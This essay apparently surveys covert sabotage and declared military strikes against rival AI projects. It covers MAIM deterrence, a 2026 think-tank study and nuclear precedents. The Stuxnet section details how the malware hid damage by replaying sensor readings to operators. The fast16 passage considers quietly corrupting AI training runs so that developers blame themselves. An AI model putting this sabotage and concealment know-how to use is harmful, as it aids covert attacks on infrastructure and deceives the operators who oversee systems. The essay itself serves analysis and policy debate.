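# Covert Sabotage and Openly Declared Enforcement Against AI Projects

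## Two ways to stop a rival's AI project by force

A government that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project has peaceful ways to hold it back, such as export controls on chips or a negotiated limit. It can also use force in two broad ways. In covert sabotage, it damages the project and hides its role. In openly declared enforcement, it attacks the project, admits the attack and gives its reasons.

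Strategists have discussed using both methods against AI projects mainly since 2023, but governments have used both against nuclear programmes for much longer. Most analysts hold the United States and Israel responsible for Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Neither government has officially acknowledged involvement. Israel announced its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor the next day, and the American president announced the US bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 within hours.

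### Means and acknowledgement

An attacker's choice of method is separate from its choice of whether to admit the attack. It can use software, insiders or explosives, and then deny the act, stay silent or claim it, so cyberattacks are not necessarily secret, nor bombings necessarily open. There are historical examples of every combination, though none of those below involved an AI project.

| Means | The suspected sponsor denies it | The suspected sponsor stays silent | The sponsor claims it |
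|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | NotPetya, 2017: malicious software spread from Ukraine to firms worldwide. The US and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. | Stuxnet: neither the US nor Israel has officially acknowledged it. | The American campaign against Islamic State's networks, which the Pentagon announced in 2016. |
| Insiders or agents | Vrbětice, 2014: explosions wrecked Czech ammunition depots. Prague blamed Russian military intelligence in 2021, and Moscow denied it. | Natanz, April 2021: a blast cut the plant's power. Iran blamed Israel and named an Iranian suspect. Israel gave no official confirmation at the time. | Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases, June 2025, with drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia. |
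| Bombs, missiles or drones | Abqaiq, 2019: drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil plant. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied it. | Syria, 2007: Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected reactor, and Israel said nothing official for more than ten years. | Osirak, 1981. |

The boundaries are less clear than a table suggests. Ukraine's operation needed both agents and drones. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the Abqaiq attack, while Iran denied responsibility. A government may also acknowledge an attack long afterward, as Israel did in 2018 when it confirmed the Syrian raid. Doing so means admitting to a lie if the government had denied the attack, but not if it had only kept silent.

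### The vocabulary

A covert action is an operation whose sponsor intends to keep its role hidden or unacknowledged, even if everyone can see the effects. A clandestine operation is one that the sponsor wants nobody to notice. Stuxnet was both while the plant's engineers took the failures for ordinary faults, but only covert once researchers had found the code. Ukraine's 2025 drone operation was clandestine until the drones took off, and Ukraine openly claimed it the same day.

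Deniability, the ability to disclaim responsibility, protects the sponsor of a covert action. It is a matter of degree and can survive wide suspicion, as it has for Stuxnet. Deniability depends on attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. A victim may reach a firm attribution in private and never publish it.

Declared enforcement is an attack or other forcible halt that the actor acknowledges and justifies in public. The actor may offer its own justification, as Israel did after bombing the Osirak reactor, or cite a rule that states agreed on beforehand. The best-known proposal for enforcing such a rule on AI came in 2023 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of advanced AI development. He called for an international halt to large training efforts and argued that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Secrecy would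 defeat the purpose of such a strike, which is to enforce the rule.

Nearly any attack on an unfinished AI system would be preventive, meaning that it would use force against a danger expected later. Pre-emption is force against an attack that is about to happen. The strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor had not started up. Many lawyers think pre-emption can sometimes be legal, but far fewer think prevention ever can be.

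Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect failure or punishment. A state deters a rival's project when its threats persuade the rival never to start, whereas wrecking a project stops it for a while. An attack that goes badly may lead to escalation, in which a conflict becomes more intense or wider in scope, usually through retaliation.

An act has legitimacy when other states accept that it was justified, whether or not it was legal. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia "illegal but legitimate". A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, and it becomes customary law when states also accept it as legally binding.

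An attack's effect is measured by delay, the extra time a project needs to reach a given capability because of the attack. If the project would have reached that capability at time *T* without the attack and in fact reaches it at time *T′*, the delay is *T′* − *T*. Nobody can observe *T*, because the attack did happen. Repair time is a poor substitute for delay. Losing a plant that takes a year to rebuild may delay the project by much less than a year if it was waiting for something else anyway, or by more than a year if its best people leave.

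### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build a system at least as capable as the best in existence. Its most visible part is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes it as specialised chips housed in massive data centres. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many simple calculations at once. Training can use more than 100,000 of them, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, and a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. The project therefore also includes a large electricity supply and equipment to cool the chips.

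A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, the chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as files, which the developer can copy to another building and a spy can steal. The remaining part of the project is its staff, who design the run, notice when it goes wrong and remember how to repeat it.

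An AI project is exposed to both methods of attack because it depends on both heavy equipment and portable knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that frontier hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that developers cannot easily put it underground, out of reach of bombs, and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". The article defends deterrence by sabotage, which requires projects to be vulnerable, so it may overstate how vulnerable they are. Its point about hardware is harder to dispute than its judgement of security, which can vary between laboratories.

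### Why a rival might fear one

Strategists worry about AI systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A government might fear that a rival will build such a system and keep control of it, or build it and lose control.

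The most extreme fear about a rival that keeps control of its AI concerns nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. One country would then hold the only usable arsenal and could dictate terms to everyone else. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, treats his claim as possible but uncertain, since nuclear forces might prove quite resistant.

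Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, gives a more sober account in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. He doubts that any of these shifts would be automatic. The state with AGI would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work.

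Whether a government attacks, though, depends less on how powerful AGI would actually be than on how powerful the government fears it will be. A preventive attacker acts before the evidence is available, so it may act on an exaggerated estimate.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most prominent theory of how states would act on this fear is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

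If a rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, other states may lose the means to defend themselves, and if the rival loses control of it, they are also in danger. Either way, they have a motive to act before the system is finished. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers will fear for their security and survival and will therefore prevent the attempt by force, through cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the compute and energy infrastructure behind them.

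Deterrence requires that governments be able to sabotage a rival's AI project, as well as have a motive to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a destabilising project relatively easy to sabotage. A government that expects rivals to cripple such a project has little reason to start one, and if every government reasons this way, the sabotage need never happen.

MAIM is both a proposed policy and a description of the position AI powers are said to be in already. The description deserves more caution than the rest. It is easy to accept that a capable state could damage a data centre, but the description also predicts that the state would risk war to do so and that the other government expects it to. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which has been through decades of crises, MAIM has never been tested in one. Some critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't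 work*, dispute that the threat would deter at all.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder of rising severity:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has come.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the finished system disappoints. The authors cite Stuxnet as the model for this rung.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply.
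4. Kinetic attack. The attacker destroys data centres physically, a step that the authors think is probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities. The conflict spreads to threats or attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The ladder puts means and acknowledgement on a single scale, which obscures some of the choices. "Overt" on the third rung describes damage that the victim can see, but the attacker need not admit causing it. A government could black out a data centre and deny it, as Russia denied NotPetya. Bombing, on the fourth rung, need not come with a statement either, as Israel's silence over Syria showed. Ordering the rungs by severity doesn't settle whether a state should acknowledge an attack, so the state would have to decide this at every rung above espionage.

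### The options in the CNAS study

Stokes's study, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, brought the subject to a wider public. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and uses "informed speculation" to explore how Washington and Beijing would behave as each came closer to it. In this scenario, the state in second place might consider using force.

Stokes writes that that state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, in the magazine Futurism). He thinks such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама*, his reason is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. This is plausible,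 but it rests on experience with ordinary targets. A government that believed AGI would decide its future might not treat an attack on the project as normal practice.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling kinetic attack the "final option", and reports that he considers it the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* repeats his remark that conventional munitions would be enough. Dir.bg reports his warning that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

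The headlines went further than the study's recommendations. In its executive summary, CNAS advises Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The summary mentions neither cyberattack nor bombing. The wording on both comes from press quotations, which differ. In Wilkins's account, the trailing state "could" attempt sabotage, while TechRadar reports Stokes as saying that the United States "should". Both outlets present him as treating AGI as inevitable, although the study expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge. The attack passages are best read as a list of options. Stokes does want the government to study those options and, according to Azernews, used an online event after publication to urge the Defense Department and the National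 Security Agency to examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese efforts.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the CNAS study as more than a list of options. It called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and stressed CNAS's ties to official Washington. It also accused CNAS of suggesting a "preemptive strike", though an attack on an AGI that China had not yet built would be preventive. The editorial is some evidence of how China would describe a declared strike, but much weaker evidence of what China would do after one.

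### Whether any state has done it

No known case of a state sabotaging a rival's AI training has emerged in the 2026 debate. As a precedent for Stokes's options, TechRadar cited Iranian attacks on commercial data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, notes that "no actual incident has occurred", but this refers only to the CNAS proposal.

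The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no sabotage has happened in secret. Training runs can produce disappointing results for ordinary reasons, and a well-run covert operation would look the same. A developer that found an intruder might prefer not to tell its investors, or its government might prefer not to make the discovery public.

Open attacks are easier to count than covert ones. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps sent attack drones against Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history and reports structural damage and disrupted power. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that such buildings are protected against intruders but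 not against drones and missiles. Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States had also attacked data centres, and the newspaper describes an early strike on one that handled banking transactions and was reportedly the main channel for paying the Revolutionary Guards.

These strikes show that a state at war will hit a data centre, but they are a poor test of an attack meant to stop an AI project. The Amazon sites sold cloud services to customers across the Middle East, and Iran struck them in retaliation, with no stated aim of holding back anyone's AI. The nearest case involving an AI target was a threat meant to protect Iran's electricity grid. According to The Washington Times, the Revolutionary Guards reportedly warned that they would hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed the grid. The evidence on attacks meant to keep a rival from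 acquiring a feared technology comes from nuclear programmes, and the best-documented covert case is Stuxnet.

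## How Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, and how much time it bought

Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a rotor. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and pipes draw off the enriched gas that remains nearer the middle. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next.

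Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was unreliable. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner traces it to an obsolete European design stolen by the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan, and estimates that it performed at best half as well as it should have. Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke. At Natanz, where each cascade held 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, fast-acting valves cut off a failing centrifuge while the others kept running. If too many cut-offs raised the gas pressure in a stage, an exhaust valve released the excess. The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system, without which, Langner argues, Iran could not have kept enriching.

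### Getting in and finding the target

Most of what is known about the operation's origins comes from two American journalists, David Sanger and Kim Zetter. Aanonsen (2025) retells their account in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. President George W. Bush was under Israeli pressure to bomb Natanz, doubted that diplomacy would satisfy Israel, and asked his staff for a third option. US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation, reportedly named Olympic Games. President Obama accelerated it after taking office in 2009, according to ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013). Aanonsen cautions that the record suffers from "opaque and selectively available sources".

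Stuxnet's code gives firmer dates. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, examines the earliest known version and dates its control servers to November 2005. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no security firm understood what it was at the time.

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet inside. Langner thinks the attackers infected the computers of outside contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors unknowingly brought it in on laptops and memory sticks. The contractors configured the Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. Version 0.5 spread only through the project files that engineers use to program these controllers, which kept it close to the people who did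 that work.

Once the program reached a suitable computer, it compared the equipment labels in the project files with a built-in description of its target. McDonald and colleagues found that this description closely matched Natanz, down to the names of the plant's modules and the number of machines in a cascade. The program then selected the six best-fitting cascades out of a possible 18. This selectivity limited accidental damage elsewhere but gave investigators strong evidence of the attackers' target.

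### Valves first, then rotor speed

Version 0.5 could wait about 30 days for the enrichment process to become steady before it attacked. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and closed the valves on most of the centrifuges. Gas kept flowing into the cascade but could not get out, so the pressure rose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* calculates that the attack shut off 110 of a cascade's 164 machines. A fivefold rise in pressure near the point where gas entered was one condition for ending the attack, and would have brought the gas close to turning solid inside a spinning rotor. Throughout the attack, the program replayed the recorded readings in a loop, so the plant appeared normal to operators in the control room.

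Langner argues that the attackers chose not to wreck the cascades. Letting the gas solidify would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause obvious to engineers. Extra strain on the rotors would instead make them fail early, perhaps days after the attack had ended.

It is unclear whether Stuxnet version 0.5 worked. McDonald and colleagues infer from the attackers' later change of method that it did not fully meet their goals. Langner considers that possible, but says somebody may simply have wanted to try something new.

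The next known version, compiled in June 2009, left the valves alone and changed the speed of the rotors. About once a month it ran one of two routines. The first commanded the rotors to speed up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. The second slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), from the same Institute, points out that fifteen minutes was probably too short for the rotors to reach the top speed, although the speeds they did reach may have been enough to break them.

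Langner found that Stuxnet played old recordings to operators only during the valve attack, although many accounts, including Aanonsen's, describe this happening while the rotor speeds changed. The speed attack used a much cruder deception. It suspended the controller's ordinary code, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating, and the frozen values looked right because a healthy centrifuge runs at a constant speed. Langner thinks experienced engineers would sooner or later have caught this with ordinary diagnostic tools, and that staff in the cascade hall could have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

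### What the disguise was for

Centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that a few more failures would not look like an attack. In 2008 Iran released press photographs of President Ahmadinejad in the control room, where a visible screen showed two centrifuges out of action. According to Sanger, as relayed by Aanonsen, the plant's managers blamed the later damage on human error. As long as they believed this, the attackers could strike again, and the engineers would doubt their own competence.

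Gradual damage also made sense because Iran had many spare centrifuges. By Langner's figures, it was operating about 4,000 in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, and that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer. After an earthquake in 1981, Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges and still built a bomb.

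Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, reproduces Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. Most of that was spent on the valve version, which Langner thinks the attackers must have tested on a full working cascade with real uranium hexafluoride. The need to stay hidden also limited how much each attack could break, since a sudden mass failure would have prompted an investigation.

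### Why the later version spread and was found

The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto memory sticks, even from computers without the Siemens software. Later builds exploited several unpatched flaws in Windows and used stolen digital certificates to look like legitimate software. Langner suggests that the attackers needed the program to spread because they had lost direct access to authorised staff, or because contractors they couldn't reach had installed the motor controls. He also speculates that the operation had passed to different people who worried less about detection, which is consistent with the code, though the code doesn't prove it.

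These additions made the program much easier to recognise as malicious. According to Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), international inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges at Natanz were failing at an unprecedented rate, and neither they nor the Iranian technicians seemed to know why. Five months later a Belarusian security firm, VirusBlokAda, investigated some computers in Iran that kept crashing and rebooting. It found Stuxnet and alerted the rest of the industry.

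By then Stuxnet had reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Langner thinks contractors at Natanz carried it to their other clients, whose networks had links to still more companies. The usual story is that a programming error let it escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller at the plant. He calls this technically impossible, because the controllers held only the attack code and not the part that spread.

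The attackers could not recall Stuxnet. They could send updates to infected computers that could reach their servers, but they had no command to disarm a controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connection to the servers, and after that Stuxnet ran entirely on its own.

The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) claims that nobody would ever have discovered the valve attack without the cruder version of Stuxnet. If so, Stuxnet is a biased sample of covert sabotage, because the public can study only the operations that come to light. Those that stay hidden may have worked better or achieved nothing.

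### How deniability decayed

In November 2010 Symantec's researchers reported that Stuxnet altered the speed of centrifuge motors. Physics Today's *Worm disabled Iran's nuclear centrifuges via their frequency controllers* (2010), summarising New York Times coverage, said it was still unclear who wrote the worm, though Israel was the prime suspect.

Iranian officials contradicted each other about the damage. On 23 November the country's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites but his staff had stopped it before it did harm. Within a week Ahmadinejad conceded that it had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Both men had reason to play down the damage, which helped the attackers keep its extent uncertain.

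The American press then began to report who had made Stuxnet. On 15 January 2011 The New York Times described what World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* calls a large and complex covert operation. On 1 June 2012 Sanger published a much fuller account in the same newspaper, and his book *Confront and Conceal* drew on interviews with American officials who had taken part. Langner estimates that Sanger had "maybe five to ten" high-ranking sources, and thinks they were eager to take credit.

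Even then, neither government formally admitted anything. In February 2013, *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, said only that the two countries were "widely believed" to be responsible. By 2026, the trade publication SecurityWeek was stating as fact that they had created Stuxnet.

The attackers therefore kept the operation clandestine for at least two and a half years, from the upload in November 2007 to the discovery in June 2010. Its authorship remained in serious doubt for perhaps two more years. Officials still have not admitted responsibility, because they can avoid doing so simply by declining to comment.

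### What it broke

The estimate of Stuxnet's damage is based on counts of the centrifuges at Natanz, which International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors made every few months. No inspector saw Stuxnet destroy a centrifuge, but Albright and colleagues concluded from the counts that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the number installed had peaked at 8,692.

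Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. For a plant of that size, this would be about 870 a year, or some 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 in roughly three months would be more than four times that rate.

The losses were concentrated in one of the plant's three modules, A26, while the older A24 ran almost undisturbed. The third, A28, had not yet begun enriching. Albright and colleagues give these counts of cascades:

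| Date | A24, enriching | A26, enriching | A26, disconnected | Whole plant, enriching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

Stuxnet remains the best explanation of the losses, but it has not been proven. The timing fits the speed attack, since twelve of A26's cascades were enriching in June 2009, when the developers compiled the new version, and the number fell from then on. The code also includes the IR-1's normal speed and a speed close to its breaking point. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor controller that Stuxnet targeted, and they thought a batch of badly made centrifuges was a possible but less likely explanation.

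Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage seems to have occurred, even though fewer machines were working. It then held steady for many months. Output remained far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce, and after February Iran used more gas for each kilogram of product. Israel National News quoted a Western diplomat who said that the Iranians had quickly replaced their broken machines. It also reported that a draft from Albright's Institute, the source of the 1,000 figure, called Stuxnet's net impact relatively minor.

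Enrichment at Natanz stopped completely once. No cascade was enriching on 16 November 2010, though 28 were running about a week later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2010). Stuxnet may have caused the halt, or Iran may have shut the plant down to clean its computers. If Iran shut it down, it also lost some production because the program was discovered.

### How much time it bought

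Estimates of the delay range from nothing to five years or more. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, suggested five years or more. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at eighteen months to two years, which is close to Langner's figure. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive".

Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, relied on the IAEA's inventories, which show that enrichment performance rose year on year, including during the period of the supposed damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as conceding that growth might otherwise have been faster, but maintaining that "there was no setback during that period".

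Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the plant with. Barzashka compares it with its own past, and by that standard it kept improving. Delay depends instead on what Iran would have achieved without the attack. Suppose that *n* cascades run for a time *t*, when *N* equally productive cascades would otherwise have been running. The plant then reaches a given stock of uranium later by

*t* × (1 − *n*/*N*).

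Iran had about 24 cascades enriching uranium in the year after June 2009. If it would otherwise have kept the 30 running in June, the delay was about two and a half months. If it would have run all 54 installed cascades, the delay was nearly seven months, or about thirteen months had that larger shortfall lasted two years. These figures attribute the entire shortfall to Stuxnet, although the IR-1 centrifuge had given Iran trouble from the start, so they are generous estimates of Stuxnet's effect. To get a two-year delay, one has to assume that Stuxnet also held back expansion in some lasting way, for example by making managers afraid to start new machines.

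The estimates also differ on what was delayed. Slower enrichment delays a bomb only if the supply of enriched uranium is what limits the programme. Langner thought Iran was in no hurry and was pursuing a long-term strategy. If so, losing some months' worth of uranium might not have changed the date of a bomb at all. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year setback. The inspection data support a delay of some months better than one of two years, but they don't rule out the longer delay.

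Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran on balance, because it taught the Iranians to guard their plants better and led the rest of the world to believe that the programme had suffered a major setback, which left Iran free to progress quietly. Any sabotage that the victim discovers could plausibly have the first effect. The second is difficult to show, because it requires that other governments would have pressed Iran harder had they known the truth. Her argument also leaves out that the Bush administration reportedly wanted an alternative to an Israeli air strike, and even a short delay could have helped a good deal with that.

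### What it took to do it

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, disputes the common belief that cyberattacks are a cheap weapon for the weak. The attackers had to gather intelligence on a secret plant, understand its centrifuges and controllers, and test the attack over several years. Few states could do this, so Lindsay thought Stuxnet slightly strengthened powerful states against weaker ones. The Cato Institute quotes him as saying that, at best, Stuxnet "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". A later analysis in the journal International Security, summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center, found that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

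The operation may still have been worthwhile, since a rich state may gladly spend more than its rival loses if it values the delay highly enough. But the expense matters for anyone who hopes to repeat the operation, because so much of it went toward attacking a single plant. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner says this change alone would have made the valve attack useless.

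Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, but he doubts that its imitators will. They could choose standardised civilian plants, which are easier to study, and they might not care about disguise, with some even wanting to claim credit. Lindsay's argument about cost is therefore strongest where the target is unusual and well guarded and the sabotage has to pass for an accident.

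### Corrupting the answer

Stuxnet broke centrifuges, which inspectors could count and technicians could replace. In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, described an older sabotage program called fast16. Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026) reports that fast16 instead introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision engineering calculations. It could also spread across a network, so an engineer who checked a calculation on a second machine might get the same wrong answer.

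SentinelLABS named three engineering programs that fast16 might have targeted but, according to SecurityWeek, had not identified the exact software. One of the three, LS-DYNA, has reported links to Iran's nuclear weapons research. A month later, Symantec found that fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium in an imploding bomb, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. The code is evidence of what its makers intended, but it doesn't show that they ever misled an Iranian weapons designer.

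Fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotage of AI training than Stuxnet is, because a training run is itself a long calculation. An intruder could quietly alter the run without damaging any chips, and the developers might blame a disappointing model on their data or their design. Iran could replace a cracked rotor from its stock without knowing why it had cracked, but a developer with a corrupted model would have to notice the problem and then work out which earlier results it could still trust.

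The parallel with AI is limited because designers of nuclear weapons can rarely check a simulation against a real explosion, while AI developers test their models repeatedly during training and may notice a fault early. Training also tolerates a good deal of numerical imprecision, so errors too small to notice might do little harm.

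## What the open strikes on nuclear sites destroyed, and how much time they bought

An attacker that plans to admit its role can use heavy bombs and return the next day to hit whatever survived. Israel openly attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again starting on 28 February 2026. All three attacks wrecked equipment that the target country could not easily replace, but probably left the country with enriched uranium that it might one day use in a bomb.

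### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a 40-megawatt research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium, which can replace highly enriched uranium in a bomb. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen unguided 2,000-pound bombs in under two minutes, and at least half of them hit the reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

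Some of its fuel survived, however. France had already delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq rushed to make a bomb from this and other reactor fuel, but the Gulf War cut the attempt short.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterwards, and his scientists turned to enriching uranium. By 1991 they were close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the programme, told CNN in 2003 that it had grown from 400 specialists to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza is a doubtful witness, since he had also claimed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was again nearing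 a bomb, but other evidence supports his claim that the programme grew much larger.

The raid still has defenders. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making that war easier. Defenders argue that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway, and that the raid forced him to give up a reactor bought from France and turn to enrichment, which his scientists had to master almost from scratch. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, since she thinks enrichment was the harder and slower route.

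The two sides disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. If Saddam would have used it for a bomb in the 1980s, the raid may have delayed that bomb by several years. If he had no firm plan until Israel attacked, the raid caused no delay and may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraq before 1981 is good, but it can't show what Saddam would have decided later. The raid also can't explain the whole decade in which Iraq had no bomb, because a war and then intrusive inspections ended the programme.

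### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It hit Natanz, the plant that Stuxnet had attacked, and killed scientists and military commanders. An Israeli ambassador said Israel had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). But Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain.

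The United States joined the campaign on 22 June in an operation that involved 125 aircraft, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count, and 30,000-pound bombs that only America owns. American bombers dropped twelve of these bombs on Fordow, two into each of six holes, apparently aiming at the ventilation shafts, and two more into the underground enrichment hall at Natanz. A submarine fired over two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran turned uranium ore concentrate into gas for its centrifuges and could turn enriched gas into the metal that a bomb needs. The next day Israel bombed the roads into Fordow to slow any return, as Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025) recounts.

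Albright's Institute concluded from IAEA reports that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Some may be recoverable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* notes that nearly 4,000 were not spinning, which made them less vulnerable to the blast. The strikes also destroyed Iran's only plant for making the gas fed into centrifuges and its main facility for making uranium metal. The Council thinks Iran could build a new metal facility fairly quickly or use laboratories elsewhere, so Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was too confident when he argued that Iran's remaining uranium hardly mattered without a way to convert it.

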